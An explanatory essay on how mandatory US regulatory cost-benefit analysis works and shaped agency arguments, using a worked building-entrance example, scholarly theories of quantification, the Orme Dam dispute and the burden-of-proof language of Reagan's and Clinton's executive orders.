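# How mandatory cost-benefit analysis changed regulatory argument, and what AI-generated analysis may repeat

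## What a regulatory cost-benefit analysis is and how a US rule is made

A cost-benefit analysis compares all the gains and losses that a policy is likely to cause, measured in money as far as possible. Since 1981, US presidents have required federal agencies to prepare one before they issue a major rule. How did that requirement change the arguments agencies could make, especially about things that are hard to price, such as dignity or privacy? And will AI-generated analyses shift the burden of proof (who must produce the evidence, and who loses if it is missing) in the same way?

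Much turns on where the analysis enters the making of a rule, and on what an agency can leave out of the total.

### From statute to court

A federal rule starts with an act of Congress that sets fairly general terms and gives an agency the power to fill in the details, partly because agencies have the technical expertise, as the Congressional Research Service explains in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process*. The agency's rules then bind people much as the statute does.

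The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default steps. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and names the law that gives it authority. Anyone may comment, usually for at least 30 days and mostly through a public website. The agency must review the comments and may change its proposal. It then publishes the final rule with its replies to the comments and a statement of the rule's basis and purpose, and the rule takes effect at least 30 days later. An agency can skip the comment stage in some cases, for example for guidance documents or when the full process would be impracticable.

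Presidents have added a review to this statutory procedure by executive order. Agencies send their "significant" proposed and final rules to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office within the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). If a rule is economically significant, which usually means an effect of $100 million or more in a year, the agency must also send a regulatory impact analysis, which sets out the rule's costs, benefits and alternatives. Presidents Nixon, Ford and Carter each had a weaker form of this review, as Sally Katzen, who ran OIRA under President Clinton, recounts in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Should Promote Rational Decisionmaking*. President Reagan made it systematic in 1981, and presidents of both parties have kept the requirement since.

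*Engaging Economics Researchers to Improve Regulatory Analysis* (Shrader and Mechanick, 2026) describes how the analysis develops with the rule. The agency drafts the two together, and OIRA and other agencies review both. The public then comments on the proposed rule and can criticize the analysis too. The agency revises, and OIRA reviews the rule and analysis again before the final rule is issued. OIRA's staff check both the quality of the analysis and whether the rule fits the president's policy.

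Most rules do not go through this process. Agencies issued 2,441 regulations in 2025, according to *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026). OIRA reviewed 449 rules that year, of which 98 were economically significant, according to *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026* (Crews, 2026), an annual survey from an advocacy group critical of regulation. The two counts do not match exactly because OIRA reviews proposals as well as final rules. President Trump recently extended the review to the historically independent regulatory agencies, and OMB instructed them in *Interim Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14215* (2025) to start submitting their drafts.

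People harmed by a final rule can usually sue. A court can strike the rule down if the agency went beyond its statute, violated a constitutional right or skipped a mandatory procedure. It can also strike down a rule as arbitrary or capricious, which in practice means that the agency did not give adequate reasons. The impact analysis matters most in court on this last ground, because a challenger can point to an effect the agency ignored or a number it cannot defend. The public comments form part of the evidence. Shrader and Mechanick cite a 2025 study by Carrigan and colleagues in which rules with better analyses survived court challenges more often. This correlation may not be causal, since an agency that is careful with its analysis is probably careful with the rest of the rule.

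### The analysis, step by step

Suppose an agency wants owners of public buildings to replace steep steps and makeshift side ramps with level main entrances. The work costs $50 million a year and prevents 3 deaths a year from falls. The agency values preventing each death at $13 million, or $39 million a year in all. It puts no price on the dignity that 2 million disabled people gain by being able to use the front door like everybody else.

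OIRA's primer for agencies, *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, sets out nine steps, and the agency has to begin by explaining why the rule is needed. The standard answer is a market failure, where ordinary buying and selling gives a poor result, such as pollution that neither the factory nor its customers pay for. OIRA also accepts other reasons, including privacy and human dignity. Its answers to agencies' common questions, *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2011), repeat that an agency does not have to find a market failure if it can identify a compelling public need. Dignity can therefore justify starting a rule, though it may not be counted in the final comparison of costs and benefits.

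The agency then sets a baseline, its best forecast of the world without the rule. Owners already replace some old entrances when they renovate, so the agency should count only the entrances that would stay unchanged without the rule. Counting the others overstates both the costs and the benefits. The agency must also choose a period to cover, typically 10 to 20 years and rarely more than 50.

The agency then lists alternatives. OIRA wants at least three: the preferred option, a stricter one and a looser one. The agency should also consider not regulating at all. A looser entrance rule might cover only large buildings, and a stricter one might also cover lifts and interior doors. If a rule has several distinct parts, the agency should estimate the costs and benefits of each separately, because the benefits of a useful part can otherwise hide the fact that another part is expensive and useless.

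The agency then tries to quantify each effect, which means stating it as a number (3 deaths avoided), and to monetize it, which means stating it in dollars. OIRA asks for both. The dollar figure is supposed to be what people would pay for a gain or accept as compensation for a loss, and OIRA prefers estimates based on what people do in real markets to estimates from surveys. Some payments do not count as costs. If owners recover part of the expense through higher rents, money moves from tenants to owners and society is no poorer. The cost is the labour and materials used for the doors.

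There is no market for going in by the front door. When an agency cannot put a dollar value on a gain in privacy or dignity, OIRA's fallback is to count the people who benefit, if possible. The 2 million in the example is such a count.

### Pricing a death and pricing the future

The largest benefit of many health and safety rules is fewer deaths, and agencies put a dollar value on it using the value of a statistical life. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives an example. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to cut their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. That $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which equals each person's payment divided by the change in their risk. It is not what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death, and EPA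 has proposed dropping the term because so many people interpret it that way.

Agencies set their own values of a statistical life. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) uses a central value of $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million, according to *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026). The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, under its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021). EPA's default is $7.4 million in 2006 dollars, which its analysts update to the year of the analysis and apply to everyone regardless of age or income.

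The choice of figure matters a great deal for the entrance rule, as the table shows. The last column divides any remaining shortfall by the 2 million people who gain access.

| Value per death prevented | Benefit of 3 deaths prevented | Monetized net benefit | Shortfall per disabled person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6.6 million (HHS, low) | $19.8 million | −$30.2 million | $15.10 |
| $13 million (the example) | $39 million | −$11 million | $5.50 |
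| $14.1 million (HHS, central) | $42.3 million | −$7.7 million | $3.85 |
| $14.2 million (DOT) | $42.6 million | −$7.4 million | $3.70 |
| $21.5 million (HHS, high) | $64.5 million | +$14.5 million | none |

The rule's benefits exceed its costs only if each death prevented is valued above about $16.7 million, which is well inside the HHS range. An agency could also count years of life instead of lives. OIRA suggests considering both, since the labour-market studies behind the usual figure may cover people whose life expectancy differs considerably from that of the people a rule protects. Most people who die from falls are old. If each of the 3 people would otherwise have lived another ten years, then at the HHS central value of $611,000 per life-year and a 3 percent discount rate, the benefit of the same doors drops to about $16 million.

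Discounting is the other calculation that can change a total this much. Costs often come early and benefits late, and economists value a dollar next year less than a dollar now, because a dollar now can earn a return. To find the present value of an amount *t* years away, the analyst divides it by (1 + *i*)^*t*, where *i* is the yearly discount rate. If the $39 million benefit arrives ten years from now, its present value at 3 percent is $39 million ÷ 1.03^10, or about $29 million. At 7 percent it is about $20 million.

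OIRA asks agencies to report results at discount rates of both 7 and 3 percent. The 7 percent rate is an estimate of what private capital earns before tax, and it suits rules that mainly displace investment. The 3 percent rate is roughly what savers have earned on long-term government debt, and it suits rules that mainly affect consumption. OMB's 2023 revision of its main guidance set the default at 2 percent, as *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* records, but the government reinstated the 2003 version in 2025. A low rate favors rules that cost a lot now and prevent harm for decades, as many environmental rules do. OIRA concedes that discounting the welfare of future generations, even at 3 percent, could create serious ethical problems.

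### Net benefits and the break-even point

Once costs and benefits are in dollars, the agency subtracts the costs from the benefits to get the net benefit. OIRA prefers this figure to a ratio because a ratio can favor a rule with a smaller net benefit. A rule that costs $1 million and yields $3 million has a better ratio than one that costs $100 million and yields $150 million, but the first leaves society $2 million better off and the second $50 million. The entrance rule has monetized benefits of $39 million and costs of $50 million, so its monetized net benefit is minus $11 million.

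That figure leaves out dignified access, which is largely what the rule is for. OIRA warns that a net total may be incomplete and misleading when an agency has been unable to monetize important effects. It recommends a break-even analysis, which calculates how large the unpriced benefit would have to be for the rule to be worth its cost. In OIRA's example, a water-quality rule costs $105 million a year, so it is worthwhile only if the cleaner rivers could reasonably be worth at least that much. For the entrances, dividing the $11 million gap by 2 million people gives $5.50 per person per year. An official who thinks dignified access is worth at least that much to the average disabled person should support the rule.

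Most people would probably find that an easy decision, but only because the agency could count who gains. If the true number were 200,000, the break-even point would be $55 per person, and if nobody had counted, the agency could not have calculated one. The calculation also never produces a value for access. Readers have to judge that themselves, while the summary table still shows minus $11 million.

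In early 2026, EPA stopped assigning dollar values to the health gains from cutting fine particles and ozone, which raised the question of how much pricing matters. The agency's spokespeople said it would still consider those effects. Caroline Cecot, a law professor and former president of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, argues in The Regulatory Review's *Benefit-Cost Analysis Under Threat* that when an agency declines to price a large benefit, it predictably gives that benefit less weight against costs that are priced. Researchers at Resources for the Future, a think tank, rebut the agency's reasons in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, partly on the ground that uncertainty has always been part of regulatory analysis. The entrance rule supports Cecot's argument. If the agency stopped pricing the 3 deaths, the total would go from minus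 $11 million to minus $50 million, even though the rule would still prevent the same 3 deaths.

The entrance rule might not need a full impact analysis. The $100 million test applies to costs, benefits and transfers separately, so OIRA's example of a rule with $50 million in benefits and $49 million in costs falls short. The entrance rule, at $50 million and $39 million, also falls short. But its benefits would reach $100 million if access were worth $30.50 a year to each person, so whether it meets the threshold can depend on a value that nobody has estimated. A rule that falls short of $100 million can still qualify if it does material harm to, say, an industry or jobs. Some departments also do more than the order requires. DOT, for example, prepares an economic analysis for every rulemaking, as it explains in *Economic Values Used in Analyses*.

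### Other arguments for the same rule

OIRA tells agencies to choose the option with the highest net benefits unless a statute requires something else, and statutes often do. According to EPA, only one federal environmental law, the Safe Drinking Water Act, explicitly calls for a formal cost-benefit analysis, and some laws forbid agencies to rely on one. The Center for Effective Government, an advocacy group, objected on these grounds in its *Comments on OMB's Guidelines for Cost-Benefit Analysis*, arguing that Congress frequently puts human life ahead of cost. The executive orders still apply to rules made under these laws, so an agency may have to publish a total that it is not allowed to use.

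The simplest of the other arguments is that a standard must be safe for health. Under the air quality provisions of the Clean Air Act, the agency decides what level of pollution protects the public and sets the limit there. Applied to entrances, the question would be which designs leave people at real risk of a fatal fall. The $50 million and the $13 million would not count, and neither would dignity, since being sent to the side door is not a health effect. If the agency judged 3 deaths a year nationwide to be a negligible risk, the rule would fail, however little it cost. Critics reply that many hazards have no perfectly safe level short of zero, so officials who may not mention cost will end up weighing it privately.

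Under a feasibility standard, the agency considers cost only to decide what the industry can afford. It requires the best protection that available technology can deliver within that limit. Here it would compare the $50 million with what owners can bear. Spread over 500,000 buildings, that is $100 a year each, so the rule would pass easily, and the agency might even have to consider a stricter one. It never has to decide what a life or a front door is worth. But affordability is a poor guide to what is worth doing. A rich industry might have to spend enormous sums on tiny gains, while a poor one could escape a duty that would save many lives.

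Someone who argues from a right would start with a single wheelchair user who cannot get in. That person has a claim whether 2 million others share it or 200, and how much they would pay for access doesn't matter, much as election officials do not ask voters what a ballot is worth to them. The agency has to show that people are shut out or treated as lesser, and preventing the 3 deaths becomes a side benefit. Cost can still excuse an owner, for example one whom the work would ruin, but the owner has to prove it. A right does not settle which buildings should come first when there is money for only some.

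Precaution matters when the facts are uncertain. Suppose engineers think there is an even chance that the old steps cause 3 deaths a year and an even chance that they cause none. In a cost-benefit analysis, the agency would use the average of 1.5 deaths, valued at $19.5 million, and the net benefit would fall to minus $30.5 million. On a precautionary view, the harm is grave and irreversible, so the agency should not wait for proof. The burden of proof would shift, with no change in the evidence, to owners who want to keep their steps, and they would have to show that the steps are safe. But rules also carry risks, such as builders dying on construction sites, so a precautionary argument can be made against a rule as well as for it. Precaution also has no bearing on the question of access, which nobody doubts.

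Finally, a regulator could argue from fairness between groups. As EPA explains, a policy passes a cost-benefit test if the winners gain enough that they could in principle compensate the losers. Nobody has to pay that compensation, and the result doesn't depend on who wins, which is what a regulator arguing from fairness would consider. In this case, disabled people have been using the side door. If owners passed the whole $50 million on to the public, the cost would be about 15 cents a year for each US resident.

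OIRA asks agencies to describe such effects separately from net benefits. The 2023 revision of OMB's guidance went further by letting agencies give more weight to a dollar when it goes to someone with a lower income. Shrader and Mechanick report that large groups of academic economists supported the revisions, while defenders of traditional cost-benefit analysis opposed the income weighting. With a weight of 2 on the gains to disabled people, the break-even point for the entrance rule would halve, to $2.75. The monetized benefit of access would still be blank, because the analysis gave it no dollar value to multiply.

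## Why officials rely on numbers: the main theories

The agency's published total for its entrance rule omits most of the benefits the rule is meant to provide. Economists usually defend this practice by saying that an incomplete total is better evidence than none. Historians and sociologists have studied the people who do the calculating, and they attribute the practice more to distrust and political habit than to the quality of the evidence.

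### Numbers as a defence against distrust

Theodore Porter, a historian of science, argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that governments took up numbers mostly because of political pressure. Many people instead credit the success of numbers in physics. Porter starts from the weak position of unelected officials. An engineer who sends a dam to one valley instead of another can't point to an election, as a member of Congress could, so when the losing valley complains, "in my judgement this was the better site" sounds like an excuse for favouritism.

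A rule of calculation solves this problem for the engineer. If the method is public, and anyone who applied it would reach the same figure, the decision no longer seems to depend on who made it. Porter calls this mechanical objectivity. The engineer gives up discretion, and an experienced engineer who was free to use judgment might well choose better sites. The figure may also be wrong, but following the rule protects the engineer from charges of bias. Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, therefore treats heavy reliance on calculation as a sign of weakness. Economists may work close to power because others assume that they only follow rules, and critics attack them when they catch them being creative.

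He compares this with income tax. A panel of wise accountants might set each person's fair share better than the tax code does, but taxpayers would soon suspect the panel of abusing its power, so they get volumes of rules instead. In the 1920s and 1930s, some leaders of the American accounting profession argued that bare figures mislead and that the public should rely on professional judgement. Regulators wanted standard categories, and the accountants had to create their own standards board to stop the Securities and Exchange Commission from dictating everything. Accountants and actuaries in Victorian Britain made much the same plea about insurance firms and won, as Jerome Ravetz recounts in "In Numbers We Trust" (1997), his review of Porter's book in *Issues in Science and Technology*. The British government was content with private understandings. The work was similar in both countries,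 but the British state had more trust in the people doing it.

Porter's main American example is cost-benefit analysis at the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds flood defences and navigation works. According to the book's chapter *U.S. Army Engineers and the Rise of Cost-Benefit Analysis*, people in the early twentieth century usually accepted the Corps's figures on its authority alone, so it had little reason to standardize them. The members of Congress who oversaw the Corps wanted projects for their own districts and did not examine the arithmetic closely.

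The Flood Control Act of 1936 required a project's benefits, "to whomsoever they may accrue", to exceed its costs. Theodore Porter thinks the Act's wording mattered no more than the enormous growth in federal spending on water projects, which gave many more people a reason to object. Electricity companies regarded public dams as creeping socialism, and railroads disliked waterways that competed for their freight. Both sent representatives to congressional hearings that had been rather friendly. They made the Army Corps of Engineers explain its sampling, its freight forecasts, its assumptions about shippers' savings and its choice of interest rate. The electricity companies also argued that the Corps had ignored how demand for power varies over the day. These opponents seldom won, but they made it much harder for the Corps to defend a project by saying that its engineers knew best.

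Rival agencies caused the Corps more trouble. The Corps and the Bureau of Reclamation, which builds irrigation dams in the West, both wanted to build a large dam on the Kings River in California. Under a presidential directive, the balance between flood-control and irrigation benefits would decide which agency got the project. But the agencies measured benefits differently, and their results contradicted each other. Congress backed the Corps, President Franklin Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the public dispute lasted more than a decade. To prevent a repeat, the agencies moved towards uniform methods under the supervision of the Bureau of the Budget, which later became OMB, and recruited academic economists to help apply them. Engineers had by then been doing cost-benefit analysis for years, and the economists were there to make their makeshift techniques more rigorous.

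The order of events supports Porter, since the methods became more detailed after each round of attacks. It is less clear that the numbers changed which dams Congress paid for. Uniform methods do not reliably end disputes. People have quarrelled over flood control in Washington State's Chehalis Basin for more than a century, and a Cato Institute article concludes that benefit-cost analysis has contributed to the gridlock.

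The Corps elaborated its calculations to defend itself, while the agencies that came under President Reagan's 1981 order calculated because the White House told them to. Porter's theory can cover both cases if the president is the one who distrusts the agency. *The Rise of Cost–Benefit Rationality as Solution to a Political Problem of Distrust* (Porter, 2007) describes standardized calculation in these general terms, as suited to officials in a constrained political situation.

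In *The Greatest Number*, an interview with Adam Florin, Porter says that the rules are a shield but also enforce a kind of equality. If a few welfare officials could hand out benefits according to their own sense of need, they might favour people whose suffering was near to them, and anyone they saw as different would do badly. Officials who have to follow a formula have less room for such favouritism.

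### What a common unit does to an argument

Porter explains why officials calculate. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Mitchell Stevens asked in *Commensuration as a Social Process* (1998) what happens to the things officials quantify. They defined commensuration as the comparison of different things by a common metric. *What's New with Numbers?* (Mennicken and Espeland, 2019) still uses that definition.

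A broken hip, a builder's wages and a humiliating entrance are different kinds of thing, but their dollar values differ only in amount. An official can therefore compare many options, and the total counts strangers, such as the 2 million disabled people in the entrance example, on the same terms as the building owners. People with little influence can use a common unit too. Campaigners for equal pay have scored jobs held mostly by men and those held mostly by women on one scale to show that employers underpay the women.

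The drawback is that reasons that can't be expressed in the unit stop counting. An analyst can record how many wheelchair users object to using a side door and what they would pay to avoid it. But their complaint is about respect, which has no line in the table, so someone who keeps raising it seems to have missed the point. A value can therefore drop out of an argument even when an analyst has carefully put a figure on it.

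Law schools are a milder example. Espeland and Michael Sauder studied how US law schools responded to a magazine ranking that scored them all by one formula, including schools whose mission was public service. Sauder recalls in *Islands of Qualities in an Ocean of Quantification* (Ossandón, Espeland and Sauder, 2021) that deans had a great deal to say about what was special at their school, but felt that the single number limited their ability to argue for it. Most also thought the ranking was a poor measure, but they still worked to improve their position in it.

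Espeland and Stevens also discuss the stronger claim that some things cannot be compared in this way at all, which is different from being hard to measure. The philosopher Joseph Raz uses friendship as an example: a person who would consider giving up a friend for the right sum has not understood what a friend is. Refusing the exchange is part of having the relationship, so a more careful survey would not find a price.

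Economists reply that every decision implies a price anyway. If a city declines to spend $50 million on entrances, then access was worth less than that to the city. This is true of budgets, and it is a good reason to be honest about what people lose when the city refuses. But it shows only that people must choose, and someone can choose between two things without thinking that money would make up for losing either. Refusing to price a benefit is also risky, because officials may give it less weight than the costs beside it, as Cecot argued about EPA's air rules.

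### The dam that the Yavapai would not sell their land for

In 1947 the Bureau of Reclamation proposed building the Orme Dam where the Salt and Verde rivers meet, near Phoenix, Arizona. The dam would have stored water for the growing city and controlled floods, but it would also have flooded nearly two-thirds of the Fort McDowell reservation, including the Yavapai Nation's cemetery (Cooper 2020, *Waters Resist*). The Bureau offered the Yavapai money, resettlement and 2,500 acres of nearby land.

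In cost-benefit terms this looks like a fair offer, since the people who lose their land get paid for it. Far more people also stood to gain from the dam than to lose their land. A 1975 editorial in the *Arizona Republic* called it inconceivable that any court would put 456 people ahead of more than a million. If the dam had been worth just $10 a year to each of a million people, each of the 456 would have had to value the land at about $22,000 a year to match the total benefit.

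The Yavapai did not think the land could be given a price. The army had marched nearly 1,400 of them to another reservation in 1875, and many died on the way. Fort McDowell was all they had left of a much larger territory. Hiawatha Hood, an elder, said: "You could fill this whole room with money and I'd still want land." Others spoke of remembering with the land and of a duty to look after it.

Espeland's *The Struggle for Water* (1998) examines the dispute through three groups: the Bureau's older engineers, its younger planners and the Yavapai. The engineers believed in the dam on its technical merits, while the planners believed in comparing alternatives systematically and involving the public in the decision. According to Dobbin's (1999) review of the book, the planners took the Yavapai's statement that the land was not for sale as a bid for more money. The mistake is understandable, because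 a cost-benefit analysis can record a refusal at any price in only two ways. It can enter an infinite cost, which would give a single landowner a veto over every public project, or it can treat the refusal as the opening of a negotiation.

In September 1981 about a hundred Yavapai walked for three days to the state capitol in Phoenix to deliver a letter to the governor. By October they had stopped the dam. The government instead adopted a plan to raise an existing dam on the Salt River and build a new one on another river.

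The planners were also on the winning side in Espeland's case, though it is often told as a defeat for calculation. McCool, in a review of *The Struggle for Water*, credits the outcome to a small tribe and an alienated group of "number-crunching bureaucrats". Systematic comparison had forced the Bureau to consider alternatives to its favourite project, which its engineers had been reluctant to do. The method misrepresented the Yavapai's reasons but still helped them keep their land. It is hard to generalize from this case because the Yavapai had a reservation, environmentalist allies and a history that made their march powerful. Most people with a hard-to-price claim against a federal project have fewer advantages.

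### Efficiency before 1981

The sociologist Elizabeth Popp Berman focuses on careers and institutions in *Thinking like an Economist* (2022). She describes an "economic style of reasoning" that is much looser than formal economics. People who use it ask about incentives, choice, competition and above all efficiency, and they think of policy as getting the most out of limited resources.

In her account, two groups of economists brought this style to Washington. One came from the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the military, and introduced systems analysis at the Defense Department in 1961. President Johnson ordered civilian agencies to adopt a version of it, a budgeting system, in 1965. That system failed within a few years, but it left behind offices of policy analysis, and new schools of public policy trained people to staff them. The other group studied industries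 and markets, and mainly influenced antitrust law and regulation.

Berman argues that these people changed what counted as a competent proposal, and that other kinds of claim then began to sound naive. Antitrust enforcers, who had worried about the political power of big companies and the survival of small ones, came to ask mainly whether consumers paid higher prices. Democrats who had wanted universal health insurance as a social right became interested in having patients share the cost. Economists pressed for charges on air pollution that would reduce it more cheaply than health-based standards. Claims of rights, equality or universal provision came up less and less when analysts drafted options, without anyone having to refute them.

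Much of this happened under Democratic presidents, and most of it before Reagan's order. Berman also argues that Democrats had absorbed the style and felt bound by it even when it weakened their own programmes, while Republicans used it only when it helped them. James Goodwin of the Center for Progressive Reform, an advocacy group, shares her concern about fairness and equity but blames industry and conservatives. *The Progressive Case Against Cost-Benefit Analysis* presents the technique as a weapon they made for attacking regulation.

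If Berman is right, much of the change had already happened by 1981, so comparing agency arguments just before and just after that year would understate it. But inflation, slow growth and better-organized business lobbying could also have made expensive universal programmes harder to win in the 1970s, even without economists. Rights also remained a basis for legislation. In 1990 Congress passed the Americans with Disabilities Act, whose central idea is equal opportunity. Berman's account fits areas where economists had their own offices better than it fits civil rights law.

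### The defence

Cass Sunstein, a law professor who ran OIRA from 2009 to 2012, argues that people who rely on intuition make predictable mistakes about risk. In *Cognition and Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2000), he lists several. People judge a danger by how easily an example comes to mind, and they adopt fears because others seem to hold them. They also focus on the danger in front of them and overlook what they would lose by removing it and any new dangers the remedy creates.

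Suppose a well-known judge falls to his death on a courthouse staircase and the public demands that the government rebuild every old entrance within a year. Officials can use an estimate of 3 deaths a year to judge the size of the problem, and an estimate of construction accidents to judge the harm that rushing might cause. Estimates can also strengthen the case for regulation when a risk gets too little attention. Fine particles kill far more people than staircases do, but their victims rarely make the news.

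Sunstein also thinks numbers help officials resist interest groups. Building owners who say a rule will ruin them have to show what it costs, and a door manufacturer who lobbies for the rule has to show that someone else gains.

Critics such as the psychologist Paul Slovic reply that ordinary people's judgments of risk reflect more than mistakes about the number of deaths. People also care whether a risk is voluntary, whether it falls fairly and how dreadful it is. Sunstein partly answers this by arguing that the value of a statistical life should vary with the kind of risk, so that the total can include dread. Timing is a harder problem for his defence. Numbers can correct an official's mistake only if the official sees them before deciding and the mistake has not already shaped them.

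Sunstein himself once had doubts about the procedure. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Agency Independence*, Livermore (2014) recalls that in 1981 Sunstein worried about the "enormous discretion" that Reagan's order gave to whoever interpreted it, chiefly the president and OIRA. Livermore, also a law professor, agrees that interpretation mattered but thinks agencies did much of it.

Livermore argues that cost-benefit analysis limits OIRA as well as giving it power over agencies, which is the effect that supporters and opponents of the review usually emphasize. Without agreed methods, a reviewer who dislikes the entrance rule for political reasons can ask for a lower value per death, then a different baseline, then another study. Where the government has a settled practice on each of these, the agency can answer that it followed the practice, and the reviewer has to attack the practice itself.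 Livermore calls this protection a safe harbor.

EPA helped develop the methods of cost-benefit analysis. The agency has far more economists than OIRA, pays for outside research, and writes its own detailed guidelines. It put a great deal of work into estimating the value of a statistical life. Livermore quotes the economists Kip Viscusi and Joseph Aldy, who found that agencies first adopted this measure because it raised their estimated benefits roughly tenfold. With its preferred values, EPA could defend an estimate that the 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act brought benefits of about $1.3 trillion in 2010. It also expanded what analysts can price by developing the idea of nonuse value, which is what people would pay to know that a river or a species survives even if they never see it.

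Livermore's evidence comes mainly from EPA, and an agency with only a few economists will not write the cost-benefit methods that the whole government uses. Established methods protect an agency's staff from White House reviewers, but much less from the agency's own political leaders, as EPA showed when it backed away from putting a dollar value on cleaner air.

In *Retaking Rationality* (2008), Livermore and Richard Revesz, who later ran OIRA under President Biden, had already made a more combative case to environmentalists. They argue that environmental groups had stayed away from cost-benefit analysis on principle while industry sent economists, and that the methods came to reflect who took part. Analysts assumed, for example, that industry cannot adapt to a rule, which keeps the estimated cost at its initial high level, and that people value only what they use, which leaves out the value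 they place on a river they never visit. Revesz and Livermore regard these as errors that better economics can correct. They want public-interest groups to take part and OIRA to review an agency's failure to regulate as closely as its rules.

This remedy costs money, and a group has to accept the common unit before it can argue about the figures. That suits an organization that wants clean air to be given a higher price, but it would have been little help to Hiawatha Hood.

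### Where the accounts part ways

Mennicken and Espeland caution against a single account of quantification, and several of these theories could be true at once. But the theories lead to different expectations about what happens when an agency has to justify a regulation in dollars.

| Account | What should drop out | Who should gain power | When officials should abandon the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
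| Porter | Expert judgement that nobody can write down as a rule | Outside challengers, and the economists who write the rules | When no powerful opponent distrusts them |
| Espeland and Stevens | Claims about respect, identity and place, even where an analyst has priced them | Whoever chooses the unit and the categories | When a group refuses the exchange and has the strength to make the refusal stick |
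| Berman | Rights, equality and universal provision, early in the drafting | Economists in policy offices | When leaders who never felt bound by the numbers find them inconvenient |
| Sunstein | Exaggerated fears and the unsupported claims of lobbies | Officials with good evidence, and the public at large | Rarely, unless a statute forbids their use or the evidence is very thin |
| Livermore | Improvised objections from reviewers | Agencies with many economists | When the methods stop being settled |
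| Revesz and Livermore | Whatever the absent groups would have defended | Any group that brings its own analysis | When one side no longer expects a fair hearing |

Dignity is a useful example for comparing Revesz and Livermore with Espeland and Stevens. If bias comes from who takes part, as Revesz and Livermore argue, a hard-to-price benefit should get a dollar value once a well-organized group presses for one, and that value should help. If the problem is the use of dollars as a common unit, as Espeland and Stevens suggest, the benefit will either go unpriced or get a dollar value that its supporters hardly recognize. The best cases for the comparison are rules where advocates worked hard on the analysis and the benefit was still difficult to price.

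Sunstein's defence depends on whether analyses change decisions. If he is right, rules whose costs far exceed their benefits should become less common, and agencies should sometimes drop or rewrite proposals because of their economists' findings. If agencies mostly choose a rule first and write the analysis afterwards, Porter's account fits better. He would expect analyses to grow longer and more uniform where lawsuits and hostile reviewers are most common, whether or not the rules improve.

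EPA's decision to stop putting a dollar value on the benefits of cleaner air is relevant to the last column. Berman would expect it, since a conservative administration set aside numbers that favoured strict rules and kept counting the costs. Porter would expect the decision to be hard to sustain, because EPA's powerful opponents can take it to court and demand its reasons. If judges let EPA omit the dollar value with little explanation, then distrust is not enough to make officials keep quantifying benefits.

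## What the executive orders and the courts required agencies to prove

An agency's opponents can demand its reasons only where a law or an order requires the agency to give them. Lawyers divide that obligation into two burdens. A party with the burden of production must put the estimate, study or explanation on the record, and loses immediately if it doesn't. The burden of persuasion determines which party loses if the full evidence doesn't settle the question.

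If the agency in the entrance example published no estimate of what the new doorways cost, it would have failed to produce evidence. If it published everything it could and reasonable readers still disagreed about whether dignified access is worth the missing $11 million a year, it would lose only if it had the burden of persuasion.

In court, the challenger formally has the burden of persuading the judges that the agency acted unreasonably. But judges normally look only at the agency's own record, and they can strike down a rule because of a gap in that record even if nobody has shown that the rule is a bad idea.

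### "Outweigh", "justify" and "may consider"

President Ford told agencies in 1974 to attach "inflationary impact statements" to large proposals. President Carter asked for fuller analyses in 1978 and told agency heads to choose the least burdensome of the acceptable approaches, according to *Reagan Orders Cost-Benefit Analysis of Regulations* (1981), a commentary in the Environmental Law Reporter. Officials still decided which approaches were acceptable. In a rule on building access, for example, they could have rejected side ramps as demeaning to the people who have to use them, and then considered cost only in choosing a design for the main entrance.

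On 17 February 1981, President Reagan's *Proclamation 4820* ended the government's emergency limits on building temperatures. He wrote that voluntary restraint and market incentives would achieve substantially the same benefit without the regulatory cost, but he gave no figures. The same day he signed Executive Order 12291, which demanded much more of his agencies by forbidding them to regulate "unless the potential benefits to society from the regulation outweigh the potential costs".

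Those words gave the agency the burden of persuasion. If benefits and costs were equal, or nobody could tell which were larger, the agency was supposed not to regulate. The order also increased the burden of production by requiring an impact analysis for every major rule, covering the benefits, the costs, who would get or bear them, and any cheaper way to reach much the same goal. OMB's director could tell the agency to collect more data and delay publication during the review.

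Reagan's order required agencies to describe benefits that had no dollar value and to evaluate them in the finding on net benefits. An official in 1981 could therefore have argued for the entrance rule, but she would have had to claim that access was worth more than $11 million a year, not just that it might be.

Nobody could sue to enforce the order, but agencies had to put the impact analysis in the rule's official record. The Environmental Law Reporter's commentary said this requirement might be one of the order's most profound effects. A court that would not hear a claim that an agency had breached the order could hardly ignore a gross arithmetical error in an analysis the agency had relied on. The commentary also predicted that the extra evidence about costs would, over the years, lead agencies and judges to favour cheaper rules.

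In 1982 Antonin Scalia, then a law professor, argued that the order had changed nothing in court. An agency that did more harm than good, or didn't care whether it did, was already acting arbitrarily, he said, unless its statute ruled out considering cost. Graham and Noe (2026) cite his argument with approval in *Durable Changes in White House Regulatory Review*. Both worked at OIRA under President George W. Bush, and Graham ran it.

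President Clinton revoked Reagan's order in 1993 and issued Executive Order 12866, which is still the main order on regulatory review. The order, reproduced in full by ASPE, a policy office at HHS, required agencies to make "a reasoned determination that the benefits of the intended regulation justify its costs". The Center for Progressive Reform interprets the change from Reagan's "outweigh" to "justify" as a move towards less formal weighing. *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* (Fraas, Lutter and Viscusi, 2026), an article in the Cato Institute's magazine *Regulation*, says that Clinton preserved the essence of Reagan's order.

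Both readings have some merit. An official who uses "outweigh" has to say whether the benefits or the costs are greater. With "justify," she can say that 2 million people should be able to use the front door and that this is a good enough reason to spend a net $11 million, without claiming to know what access is worth. The agency still has the burden of persuasion, but it is lighter. Clinton also told agencies to regulate only where the law requires it or there is a compelling public need.

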